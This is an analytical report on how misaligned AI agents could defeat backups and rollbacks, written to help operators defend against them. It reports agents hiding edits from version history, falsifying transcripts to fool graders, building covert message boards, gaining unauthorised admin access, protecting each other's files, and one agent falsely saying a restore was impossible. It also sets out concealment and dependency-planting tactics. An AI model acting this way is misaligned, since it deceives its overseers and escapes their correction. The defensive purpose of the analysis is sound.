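Together, these surveys suggest that attackers often reach the backups, and that most victims still recover something but far fewer recover everything.

### How far the comparison applies to AI agents

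The 57% success rate is more relevant to AI agents than the 94% figure, because it measures how well ordinary backups withstand attack. The 94% figure can't be used to estimate how often an agent would try, because ransomware operators have already decided to prevent recovery, whereas an agent's attempts would depend on its motives.

For an agent, the true rate could be higher. Criminals usually start outside an organisation and have to obtain working credentials. Sophos' 2026 survey found that 79% of attacks began with the theft or misuse of credentials. Unit 42 (2026), the incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that weaknesses in how organisations manage accounts and access played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. The laboratory's research agent, by contrast, receives working credentials on its first day. If its task already involves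 the data store, it also doesn't need time to learn where everything is.

There are also reasons to expect a lower rate. The laboratory chooses the agent's credentials before it starts and can limit them to one data store, whereas successful ransomware operators often obtain administrator accounts that control much of a network. An agent's commands also usually pass through software the laboratory runs, which can record or refuse them. Keeping backups under a separate account should therefore work better against an agent with narrow access than against a criminal who has taken over the system that manages all accounts.

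A dishonest employee may be a closer parallel because, like an agent, the employee has legitimate access from the start. Malicious insiders were behind 6% of the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant identified in 2025, and most of them were North Korean IT workers. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days before discovery for these cases, the same as for espionage. If a misaligned agent corrupted a dataset and went unnoticed for that long, a 30-day history would have lost its last clean snapshot about three months before anyone noticed.

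The comparison with ransomware is weakest on timing. Ransomware operators have to reveal themselves to get paid, so they must destroy clean backups rather than wait for them to expire. An agent that wants its changes to stay has no reason to announce them. It could hide them and leave every backup alone until the clean ones expire. Surveys of attacks on backups don't count backups lost this way, and a laboratory that finds no deletion attempts in its agent's logs can't conclude that it still has a clean restore point.

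## Changes made where the restore does not reach

A restore can fail even when the restore point is clean and nobody has tampered with it. The restored parts have to work with everything outside the recovery boundary, where the agent's changes remain, and the mismatch can cause new problems even if the agent meant no harm.

### Old states joined to current ones

Wu and colleagues describe this with a formal model. It treats an agent system as a set of components that change independently, such as the agent's conversation, its project files and the programs it has running. In slightly simplified notation, the symbols are:

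- P₁ to Pₙ are the components.
- sᵢ[k] is the state of component Pᵢ after its kth change. Components change at different rates, so the conversation may be in its 200th state while the files are in their 14th.
- K is the set of components that a checkpoint covers, which makes it the recovery boundary.
- C is the checkpoint. It holds one saved state, sᵢ[kᵢ], for each component in K.
- ρⱼ is the state of a component outside K after the rollback. This may be its current state, an earlier one if the component has restarted, or one that the software rebuilt from another source.
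- W(t) is the state of the outside world at time t, including remote services, databases and mailboxes.

A rollback at time t to checkpoint C produces the combination

X = (sᵢ[kᵢ] for every Pᵢ in K; ρⱼ for every Pⱼ outside K; W(t)).

Only the first part of X comes from the checkpoint.

For the laboratory's research agent, P₁ is the conversation, P₂ is the project files on its machine (including the data-cleaning script), and P₃ is the programs running there. The data store and the job scheduler are on other machines, so they belong to W. Suppose the agent's software makes a checkpoint at noon on Monday and saves only project files, so K contains only P₂. By noon on Wednesday, the agent has rewritten the script, used it to change thousands of labels in the data store, and submitted 25 experiments.

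If the laboratory now rolls back, it gets Monday's script with Wednesday's conversation, running programs, labels and job queue. That combination never existed before. The agent's conversation describes a script that is no longer there, and the labels come from a version that the laboratory has just removed.

Widening the boundary would not solve the problem. If K also included P₁ and P₃, the restore would return everything on the agent's machine to its state at noon on Monday. The 25 experiments would still be running, but the agent would have no record of submitting them or of changing the labels. The laboratory could restore the data store separately, but its nightly snapshots are from Sunday night and Monday night, so neither would match the restored machine.

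### A scan result that outlives its files

Mixed states are most dangerous when one part of the system holds a record that another part is safe. Suppose a coding agent removes malicious code from a repository before release, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. A rollback then restores the malicious files, but the agent keeps the scan result. The agent releases the malicious files as verified, even though the scan and the checkpoint were both genuine.

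This rollback broke what Wu and colleagues call *execution continuity*. After a recovery, the states, decisions, assumptions and effects that matter for security must fit together as they could have in some valid run without a rollback. A rollback can break continuity by creating a state that no such run could reach, as in the scan example. It can also restore a reachable state from which the agent takes a step that no such run would allow, such as using a one-time approval twice.

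The researchers produced the scan failure in practice with Hermes, whose rollback restores the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. One remedy would be to store a digital fingerprint of the scanned files with the scan result and reject the result if the files no longer match the fingerprint.

The paper identifies five ways in which a rollback can break continuity:

1. *Incomplete internal state coverage.* The checkpoint omits a component that the resumed work depends on. That component may keep a newer state, as the scan result did, or fall back to an older one. For example, an agent approves a deployment file, a crash destroys the file, and the software rebuilds it from its original template. The agent may then deploy the template because its saved state says that the file passed.

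2. *Inconsistent checkpoint state.* The checkpoint covers the right components, but their saved states come from different points in the work. If one saved state reflects an event, the others should reflect whatever led to that event. Cline allows a user to restore the files, the task history or both, so a user who restores only the files may leave a history that records passing tests for code that is gone.

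3. *External state mismatch.* The restored state depends on a fact about the world that has changed. Wu and colleagues write Γ(s, W) = 1 if the assumptions in state s hold in world W, and 0 if they do not. The failure occurs when Γ was 1 at the checkpoint and is 0 at the rollback. A restored mailing list for confidential documents might still include an employee who has since left.

4. *Unbound nondeterministic replay.* The resumed agent repeats a step and gets a different result, because language models and many tools do not give the same answer every time. An approval based on the first result may remain in force, and repeated rollbacks give repeated chances. If a quality check samples the research agent's data at random and catches a certain fault 90% of the time, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

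5. *Unrecorded external effects.* The rollback erases the agent's record of something it has already done outside. The agent may do it again, for example by paying an invoice twice, or the effect may be left with nobody managing it. If an agent obtains a new cloud access key and a rollback erases the record, the agent will request another key while the first stays active.

### How often ordinary restores go wrong

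Wu and colleagues tested five of the 12 systems they examined: LangGraph, Hermes, Cline, E2B and CrewAI, a framework that coordinates several agents. They took 347 task traces from two public benchmarks, covering command-line work, databases and a simulated household, and ran the tasks on all five systems, for 1,735 executions in total. In each execution they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own rollback function, then reran the later steps as needed. Adding up their counts by type of boundary gives the following rates.

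| Failure | Agent's working state (LangGraph, CrewAI) | Project files (Hermes, Cline) | Virtual machine (E2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state coverage | 90.5% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint state | 0% | 70.5% | 0% |
| External state mismatch | 14.3% | 6.3% | 15.9% |
| Unbound nondeterministic replay | 72.6% | 71.3% | 50.4% |
| Unrecorded external effects | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

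Saving the whole virtual machine eliminated both kinds of internal failure in these tests, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it did not eliminate mismatches with the outside world. Restoring more state, but not all of it, can introduce a new problem. Systems that restored project files had fewer coverage failures than those that restored only the agent's working state, but they often left the files and the conversation at different points in the work.

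The averages don't show how much systems of the same type differed. LangGraph had external mismatches in 28.5% of its executions, while CrewAI had none. The researchers attribute CrewAI's result to its checkpoints falling before the tasks depended on anything external. Rates of unrecorded external effects were low mostly because few of the tasks used outside services. A research agent that submits experiments all day would probably have more of these failures.

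Wu and colleagues used a broad standard for the 90.5% figure. They counted a state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, so the figure does not mean that nine restores in ten caused a security breach. AI agents did most of the classification, but the researchers checked every case by hand and found few errors. They built attacks from 30 of the confirmed failures and all 30 worked, so at least some of these mixed states are exploitable.

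In every failure in the table, the agent was doing an ordinary task and the rollback function worked as designed, so such failures can happen without a hostile agent or a corrupted checkpoint. Even in the paper's three detailed attacks, the attacker was an outsider who controlled a tool, a service or an instruction file, and the agent had no harmful aim.

### What a hostile agent adds

A misaligned agent could choose where to make its changes. Suppose the laboratory can restore its repository and data store but not its job scheduler, and 90% of the research agent's changes in a normal week are made in the first two. If its accidental mistakes were distributed the same way, the laboratory could undo about 90% of them. But an agent that wanted its changes to last could make them all in the scheduler, and the restore would undo none of them.

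The agent would not need inside knowledge to do this, because the public documentation for most tools describes what a restore does and does not cover. The agent could also influence which states the software saves, since in Hermes and Cline the agent's own edits and commands trigger the checkpoints.

Such an agent might sometimes want a rollback. If the operators approve an action on Monday and withdraw the approval on Tuesday, restoring Monday's conversation could bring the approval back. An agent could also cause a failure in the hope that someone restores an earlier state and gives it another attempt at a random check. Wu and colleagues showed that outsiders can exploit rollback in similar ways, but they did not test whether an agent would plan this on its own.

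A restore does put one obstacle in the agent's way. If the boundary includes its conversation, an agent restored to Monday no longer knows what it planned on Tuesday. It can continue only if there is a record of the plan outside the boundary or it thinks of the same plan again. Both seem to have happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026.

### The message boards at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes, isolated environments created for individual runs. The agents fetched software packages from an internal server that many sandboxes shared. Deleting or resetting a sandbox did not affect anything its agent had stored on that server.

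According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file of their own to the server on 20 April. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own. The notes became a message board, and an internal team saw an agent using it around 26 May.

On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator access to the server and created accounts there. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation and its use of the board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

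Heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and altered settings. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server that stored their notes differently.

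The research organisation METR investigated what happened next, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that had used the main board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents also copied private data. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warns that some errors probably remain, but the counts come from a copy of the board and about 1,300 agent transcripts.

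The new board also preserved information that individual agents lost. Sandboxes sometimes reset mid-run. According to METR, a reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, and agents seem to have started saving copies of their notes there for that reason. The agent that started the main board also passed its findings to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger remaining budget. Restoring or deleting the first agent would not have removed what the second had learned from it.

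### What the rebuild left in place

The rebuild appears to have removed the old notes. OpenAI told METR that the new server started empty, so the 8 July agents probably did not learn about message boards from the earlier one. OpenAI had also blocked the known weakness and stopped giving new research runs the shared credential that agents had used before.

But agents in separate sandboxes still shared one server, where they could see traces of each other's activity, and many still had tasks that were probably impossible. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance, so the rebuild repaired the server's security but did not aim to stop agents from communicating.

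OpenAI also says that the internal research agents that found the new way to leave notes had undergone training while the first board existed. Its later review found that, in rare cases, agents had learned during training to use improvised channels, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this probably made it more obvious to the research agents that they could use the server as a message board.

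It is therefore reasonable to infer that the habit survived the rebuild in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. But METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and its account of the main board also fits an agent discovering the idea independently. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that it could leave entries on the server and that other agents were using the server, so it asked them for help. It did not know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier. A capable model with no such training might also have asked for help in this way.

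OpenAI could separate the two explanations by training a comparable model without access to any improvised channel, then giving it the same tasks on the same kind of server. If that model set up boards just as often, the environment would be the main cause. Using a checkpoint from before May would be a weaker test, because that model would also be less capable.

If the weights did carry the habit, they were outside the recovery boundary. In Wu and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had joined a fresh server to a model that training had already changed. Rebuilding the server again would have left the same model ready to start another board.

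A later episode gives clearer evidence that leftover files matter. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the server's cache and used it to regain administrator access. The stored files were enough for them to do this without having learned a habit from the earlier agents.

OpenAI's second response covered far more than the first. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the affected machines, database and storage. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage. But it found one more version in use and shut it down on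 29 July.

### Memory, accounts, scheduled jobs and other agents

The agent's memory is one of the easiest things for an ordinary organisation to miss in a restore, because many agents keep long-term notes separately from the files they work on. If the research agent has noted that certain labels are wrong and need correcting, it may read that note after the restore and make the same changes again.

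Restoring the agent's memory as well will not always help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and estimates that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original fault would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run and had its visible effect much later, so a recent checkpoint would often have already included the fault. An AI model made these judgements from reading the records, and nobody performed the restores.

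The same paper describes an agent that had to ask a colleague for information in a simulated software company. It renamed the account it was using to the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent would have erased its mistaken belief that it had asked the right person, but the account would have kept the wrong name. Access keys and extra user accounts are a worse case of the same problem, because someone can keep using them after the restore.

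Scheduled jobs can reverse a restore even when no agent is running. Suppose the research agent sets its altered cleaning script to run every Sunday night, and the scheduler keeps its own copy of the script. The laboratory restores the repository and the data store on Wednesday, and everything looks correct until the job runs again and rewrites the labels. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to pause the scheduler before the restore and review every job that the agent created or edited after the restore point.

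Other agents may hold copies of a change and put it back. METR describes a group that had placed an altered file in the shared server's cache. When the file disappeared and the agent in charge of it did not respond, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded its own copy. METR also found two agents that had agreed to keep each other's altered files in place, apparently to guard against crashes rather than operators. This arrangement would still have defeated a restore that covered only one of them.

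Before restoring, the laboratory should list everything the agent could have written to since the restore point, including places where nobody has noticed a change. For each item, it can restore an earlier state, remove what the agent added, or check that nothing is wrong. Precise records make the checking easier. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in their agents' saved states whose meaning depended on outside conditions, such as "now" and "current state". If the research agent records that it approved version 212 of a dataset rather than "the current dataset", the laboratory can tell after a restore whether the approval still applies.

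## Hiding changes so that nobody thinks to undo them

Operators restore a system only after they learn that something is wrong with it. They also need to know when the harmful change happened, so they can choose a clean restore point, and what it affected, so they can decide what to restore.

An agent that hides a change can defeat a rollback without touching any restore points if the change goes undetected for longer than the restore points are kept.

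### Four ways to hide a change

An agent can avoid recording a change, alter the record later, leave a true record that misleads, or give its user a false report.

| | What the research agent might do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Change never recorded | Change labels through a route that no log covers | Comparing the labels with an older copy |
| Record altered afterwards | Log the change, then delete or rewrite the entry | A copy of the log that the agent can't reach |
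| True record that misleads | Commit the change with the description "formatting fixes" | Someone reading the change itself |
| False report to the user | Tell the team that it changed nothing | Checking the claim without the agent's help |

Software that checks a log for gaps or alterations won't catch a misleading record, because the log is complete and unaltered. METR found examples of such records in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. The repository recorded the change accurately, so anyone who read the code could have seen the problem, but a busy reviewer who read only the description would have had no reason to check the code.

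An automated reviewer may not do much better. The AI agent that wrote up this episode for METR did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either reviewer lied, but found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

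### Edits kept out of the version history

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took further steps to keep those edits out of the Git history. Anyone who reviewed the history would have found no commit to question or revert.

Anthropic reports that during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden, and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Its automated monitoring, which examines transcripts of coding sessions afterwards, found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million. It found no clear case in the final version.

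The company's researchers also examined the model's internal activity with two tools. One links patterns of activity to concepts such as concealment, and the other turns the activity into short descriptions. In what appears to be the same file-editing episode, the model wrote a code comment that gave an innocent reason for removing the traces, which was to keep later comparisons of the files clean. But while the model ran the clean-up, patterns linked to strategic manipulation were active, and the second tool produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for that step.

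In another episode, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. No worrying internal patterns were active when the model wrote the search, but patterns linked to cheating became active once it had seen the answer. This suggests that the model found the answer by accident and then deliberately covered that up, which would be hard to tell from the search alone.

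These tools do not conclusively show what a model intended. In a third episode, the model planned a way around a safety check that had blocked a command. Patterns linked to secrecy were active, but the verbal descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the patterns tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. If so, the file edits were circumvention rather than resistance to correction. This reading is plausible, since each concealment protected a result that the user had asked for. But whatever the motive, an operator who needed to undo the edits would not have found them in the history.

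### What a low measured rate can miss

Monitoring counts only the concealment it detects. Anthropic notes that its monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions, but that none of them were subtle. The model may have made no subtle attempts, or the monitoring may have missed them.

Suppose 10 million transcripts contain 5 clumsy cover-ups and 200 skilful ones. A monitor that catches every clumsy case and 2% of the skilful ones finds 9, or 0.9 per million, when the true rate is 20.5 per million. An operator could estimate how many cover-ups the monitor misses by planting known ones and counting how many it flags, but this works only if the planted cases are as skilful as the real ones.

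Two other findings from Anthropic make this more than a theoretical worry. In tests before internal release, an early version was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. In one training episode, internal evidence suggested that the model was working out how to disguise its actions from an automated grader. None of this appeared in its written reasoning, so a monitor that read only that reasoning would have missed it.

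The rate also depends on how often the agent has something to hide. If an agent breaks a rule in one session out of 10,000 and conceals one violation in ten, it conceals a violation in 0.001% of sessions. An operator whose agent runs into barriers every day could see far more concealment from the same model. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in other uses, particularly where the possibility of a cover-up is more obvious to the model.

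Anthropic held the first version back from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff examined it, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use. The company says earlier testing missed this behaviour because it was rare, automated tests had difficulty imitating very long sessions, and the short window encouraged staff to look for blatant failures.

### Transcripts that agents falsified

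The agents that attacked Hugging Face were more interested in altering records of their own work. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR analysed expressed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. METR found false entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%). In one, a command that should have printed one word appears to have printed another.

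All the falsification METR found was small in scale and consisted of obvious tests. The 7% also doesn't apply to agents in general, because nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, where others were sharing the technique.

The agents tampered because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved their tasks in the permitted way, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering always concerned the scorer and never human investigators. This again fits circumvention better than resistance to correction, but the same false entries would mislead a person trying to work out what an agent had changed.

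Investigators could find tampering more easily because the agents made no apparent effort to disguise their chain of thought, which often described the tampering openly, and because the steps they took to prepare a falsification stayed visible in the transcript. METR still can't rule out subtler cases. Its automated search missed some tampering the researchers knew about, and successful tampering might leave no trace. METR considers extensive hidden tampering unlikely because it would expect to have seen some attempts of intermediate skill and found none.

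Many agents also aimed to remove earlier entries that showed they had broken the rules, but METR found no case in which they succeeded. Agents often edited the log files they could reach, but these edits did not affect the transcripts METR examined, which a separate mechanism recorded.

METR's 7% figure seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may have meant only changes to entries already stored, which would reconcile the two. In the cases METR describes, the recording system stored the information it received, but that information was false. In terms of the four kinds of hiding, the agent's real action was never recorded, and a false entry took its place.

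### The Replit agent's false report

After Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in 2025, it told him that a restore was impossible. If he had believed the agent, he would have left a working restore point unused, with the same effect as if the agent had destroyed it.

It's hard to say whether this was an error or a deception. According to IT Brew, Replit said the agent had made the claim up, and responded by having it search the company's documentation before answering. That is a sensible remedy if the agent didn't know about the restore function, but it would do little about an agent that knew and lied. Replit has an interest in calling this an error, but the agent's behaviour also supports that explanation. It admitted the deletion and called it a catastrophic error in judgment, which would be odd if it was trying to keep the deletion from being undone.

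Researchers could get better evidence by asking the agent many times whether deleted data can be restored. The agent would have deleted the data in some cases and someone else in others, and a working restore point would exist in half of the cases. An agent that doesn't know the answer should sometimes wrongly say yes and sometimes wrongly say no, whoever deleted the data. If it says no mainly after its own deletions, ignorance probably isn't the reason.

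In a clearer case found by Anthropic's monitoring, a user had told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to take only actions that changed nothing. The model tried to post a comment online with a command that also printed a false message that it was not really posting. When the command was blocked, the model claimed it had been an accident, but the false message was part of the command, so the model had prepared it before acting. Anthropic found clearly dishonest behaviour of this kind in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs.

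Operators can protect themselves against a false report without first deciding whether it was a lie. After any damage, the laboratory should look for restore points in the backup system itself and treat what the agent says about whether they exist as a guess.

### Chaining log entries together

To find changes that an agent has failed to report, operators need a log they can trust. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists what the log should contain, including the agent's identity, who authorised it, what data it accessed, what it did and when. The software should write each entry when the event occurs, because an account written at the end of a task is only as reliable as whoever writes it.

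Most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, usually with a hash function. This function turns a record of any length into a short number called a hash, and nobody has a practical way to find a second record with the same hash. In a hash-chained log, the hash of each entry depends on its contents and on the hash before it:

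hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

In a toy hash chain, each hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the number in the new entry, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. Suppose three entries record that the research agent read 500 labels, changed 40 of them and ran 6 checks. The first hash is 15, the remainder of 500 ÷ 97. The second is 48, the remainder of (7 × 15 + 40) ÷ 97. The third is 51, the remainder of (7 × 48 + 6) ÷ 97.

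The agent now wants the log to show that it changed only 4 labels.

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Altered record | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read 500 labels | 15 | Read 500 labels | 15 |
| 2 | Changed 40 labels | 48 | Changed 4 labels | 12 |
| 3 | Ran 6 checks | 51 | Ran 6 checks | 90 |

If the agent alters entry 2 and leaves the hashes alone, anyone who recomputes the second hash gets 12 instead of the 48 in the log. If the agent replaces 48 with 12, the third hash no longer matches, because it should now be 90. If the agent replaces the third hash as well, the log is consistent again, and nobody can detect the change by inspecting the log alone.

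So the newest hash must also be stored somewhere the agent can't reach. If the laboratory sent 51 to a separate machine after the third entry, it can compare that number with the 90 in the altered log and see that something has changed. It could also tell if the agent had deleted entry 3, because the log would then end in 48.

An operator can use the outside hash to prove that the log has changed, but not to recover what it used to contain. To undo the 40 edits, the operator needs to know which labels the agent changed, so it is better to send complete log entries to the separate machine whenever the connection allows.

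### Entries written before a takeover

Suppose the laboratory sends the newest hash to the separate machine once an hour. An agent that takes over the logging machine 50 minutes after the last transfer could rewrite those 50 minutes without contradicting the outside copy. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a way to protect entries made during such a gap. Leaving out encryption and access rules, their method adds a seal to each entry:

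- Yₙ = H(Yₙ₋₁, entry n) is the hash chain, as before.
- Zₙ = MAC(Aₙ, Yₙ) is the seal. A MAC, or message authentication code, is a number that only someone with the secret key Aₙ can compute.
- Aₙ₊₁ = H(Aₙ) is the key for the next entry. The machine computes it and then permanently erases Aₙ.

A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, from which it can calculate all the others and check every seal. The logging machine holds only the current key. If the agent takes over after the third entry, it finds only A₄. To alter entry 2, it would have to replace the second and third seals, which requires A₂ and A₃. It can't get those from A₄ because nobody can run the hash function backwards. This property is called forward security.

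The agent can still delete entries, but it can't pass off the shortened log as complete. A properly closed log ends with a sealed final entry. If the agent removed entries 2 and 3 and tried to close the log after entry 1, it would need A₂ to seal the closing entry. Schneier and Kelsey stress that their method doesn't prevent deletion and detects it only once the trusted machine checks the log.

The method also doesn't protect entries written after the takeover, when the agent controls what the machine records. Kelsey added in a later message, in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

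Taking snapshots for rollback can also undermine this design. If the laboratory takes a nightly snapshot of the logging machine, each snapshot may contain the key in use at the time. An agent that finds the key in Monday's snapshot can calculate every later key, then alter and reseal any entry logged since Monday. The laboratory would have to keep the keys out of its snapshots, since the method depends on old keys being erased.

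Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, more pessimistically treat the logging machine as untrustworthy from the start, because operators don't know when it has been compromised. Each time a program adds an event, it receives a signed hash covering the whole log up to that point, which it must immediately send to outside auditors. The auditors later ask the machine to prove that particular events are still present and that newer versions of the log agree with older ones. If the machine can identify a hash that nobody will check, it can tamper with the events that hash covers, and the log is then not tamper-evident by the paper's definition.

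Frequent checks would be impractical if each one required the whole chain. Crosby and Wallach therefore arrange the hashes in a tree, in which each hash covers the two below it and the top hash covers the whole log. A proof needs roughly one hash for each level, and a log with 80 million events has about 27 levels. To prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of that size, a simple chain might need 800 MB of data, while their prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype could add 1,750 events per second on one processor core. Certificate Transparency, a system for logging the certificates that identify websites, uses this kind of tree (Nordberg, *Auditable logs?*, 2014).

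In this scheme, a legitimate restore of the logging machine looks like an attack. A machine restored from an earlier snapshot continues its log from that point, just as a compromised machine could after deleting its latest entries, and the new log would not match the hashes the auditors already hold. The laboratory should therefore keep its logs outside the systems it rolls back, so that undoing the agent's work doesn't also erase the record of it.

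### Changes that never reach the log

Everything described so far protects entries already in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The log guarantees that nobody can alter recorded events undetected, but not that every event is recorded.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that better cryptography can't close this gap. Suppose that in one week the research agent makes 4,000 permitted changes and logs them all. In another week it makes the same 4,000 changes plus 40 forbidden ones, but logs only the permitted ones. The two logs and their hashes are identical, so both pass every check. Authentic entries supplied by the agent's own software therefore can't show that the agent broke no rules, although a single authentic entry, together with a complete record of the agent's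 permissions, can be enough to show that it broke one.

The paper cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, because the chain protected whatever the software supplied, including the fabrications. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small and the researchers chose the cases, but the difference is what we would expect from the proof.

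Software outside the agent's process therefore has to record the agent's actions, whether or not the agent reports them, and the agent must not be able to change that software. In the laboratory, the data store can record every write it receives, and the scheduler can record every job. If the data store lists 4,040 changed labels and the agent's log lists only 4,000, the laboratory knows which 40 changes are missing from the log and when the agent made them. It can then choose a restore point and check what the restore has to cover.

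Outside recording also has gaps. A recorder captures only the changes that pass through it, although one running beneath the operating system can cover more of a machine. If several agents share an account, the data store's records won't show which of them made a change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that complete logs may also contain personal data and access credentials. This makes the logs worth stealing.

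The laboratory can't tell from even a complete log that a change is harmful if the change looks like ordinary work. If the agent corrupted 2% of the labels, the data store would record those edits as accurately as it records corrections. To catch them, the laboratory has to examine the data. If it checks 200 randomly chosen labels against a trusted source, it has about a 98% chance of finding at least one bad label (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If the agent corrupted only 0.05% of the labels, the chance falls to about 10%, and the laboratory would have to check roughly 6,000 labels to reach 95%.

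## Making a change too costly to undo

Suppose the laboratory has found the bad labels, knows when the research agent changed them, and still has a clean copy of the data. The laboratory may decide not to restore that copy because three weeks of other work depends on the altered version.

A dependency here is later legitimate work that would break or be lost if someone removed an earlier change. An agent trying to make a change last could rely on dependencies instead of destroying restore points or hiding what it did. The operators could still undo the change, but would choose not to because of the later work.

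### Kinds of dependency

Technical dependencies are in code, data and credentials. Research dependencies arise when someone uses earlier results to design or interpret new experiments. Human dependencies arise when people rely on a feature or plan around it. All three can grow through ordinary work, and an agent could also deliberately create or hide them.

| | Grows by itself | Planted or concealed |
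|---|---|---|
| Technical | Other scripts start to read a column that the agent added to the cleaned data | The agent ties a harmful edit to a bug fix that other scripts need |
| Research | The team chooses a model design because of an early result, then tests only variants of it | The agent's records leave out which version of the data each experiment used |
| Human | Colleagues plan their week around a report that the agent produces | The agent offers colleagues a convenience that works only while its change stays |

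Software can trace many technical dependencies. It can't trace a decision that someone made in a meeting after looking at a chart.

A lot of work can come to depend on a fault without anyone planning it, because faults tend to enter early and show late. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews, the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Those tasks were short, but the same proportion of a 30-day project would be 20 days of work built on a fault before anyone saw its effect. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

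### The operator's decision

An operator should roll back a change only if leaving it in place is expected to do more harm than the lost work, downtime and compensating actions combined.

Suppose the research agent alters a data-cleaning step, and the laboratory then runs 10 experiments a day for 20 days. Of these 200 experiments, 60 use the altered data. A full restore returns everything to the day before the change and discards all 200. A selective restore undoes the alteration and repeats only the 60 affected experiments.

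Suppose each experiment costs $500 to repeat, any restore costs $5,000 in downtime and compensating actions, and leaving the change in place would cause $50,000 in expected harm.

| Option | Experiments to repeat | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full restore | 200 | $105,000 |
| Selective restore, if the laboratory knows which 60 are affected | 60 | $35,000 |
| Checking all 200 at $50 each, then a selective restore | 60 | $45,000 |
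| Leaving the change in place | 0 | $50,000 in expected harm |

If the laboratory knows which experiments used the altered data, it should choose the selective restore. If the records don't show this, it has to check each experiment, repeat all 200 or do nothing. Checking is worthwhile at $50 per experiment but not at $80, when the total comes to $51,000. An agent could therefore make its change last just by making the records harder to follow, even with every restore point intact.

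The cost of undoing a change can rise faster when experiments build on earlier results. Suppose that 30% of experiments still use the altered data directly, and that each of the others builds on one randomly chosen result from an earlier day since the change. Some of those results are affected, so the error spreads. After 20 days, about 138 of the 200 experiments would be affected instead of 60. Even with perfect records, a selective restore would cost about $74,000, and by this measure the laboratory would do better to leave the change in place.

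Operators deciding whether to roll back can count the experiments they would lose, but they have to guess what harm a corrupted dataset will do later, so they may give too much weight to the lost experiments. If they suspect that the agent acted deliberately, they should raise their estimate of the harm, because the change they found may not be the only one.

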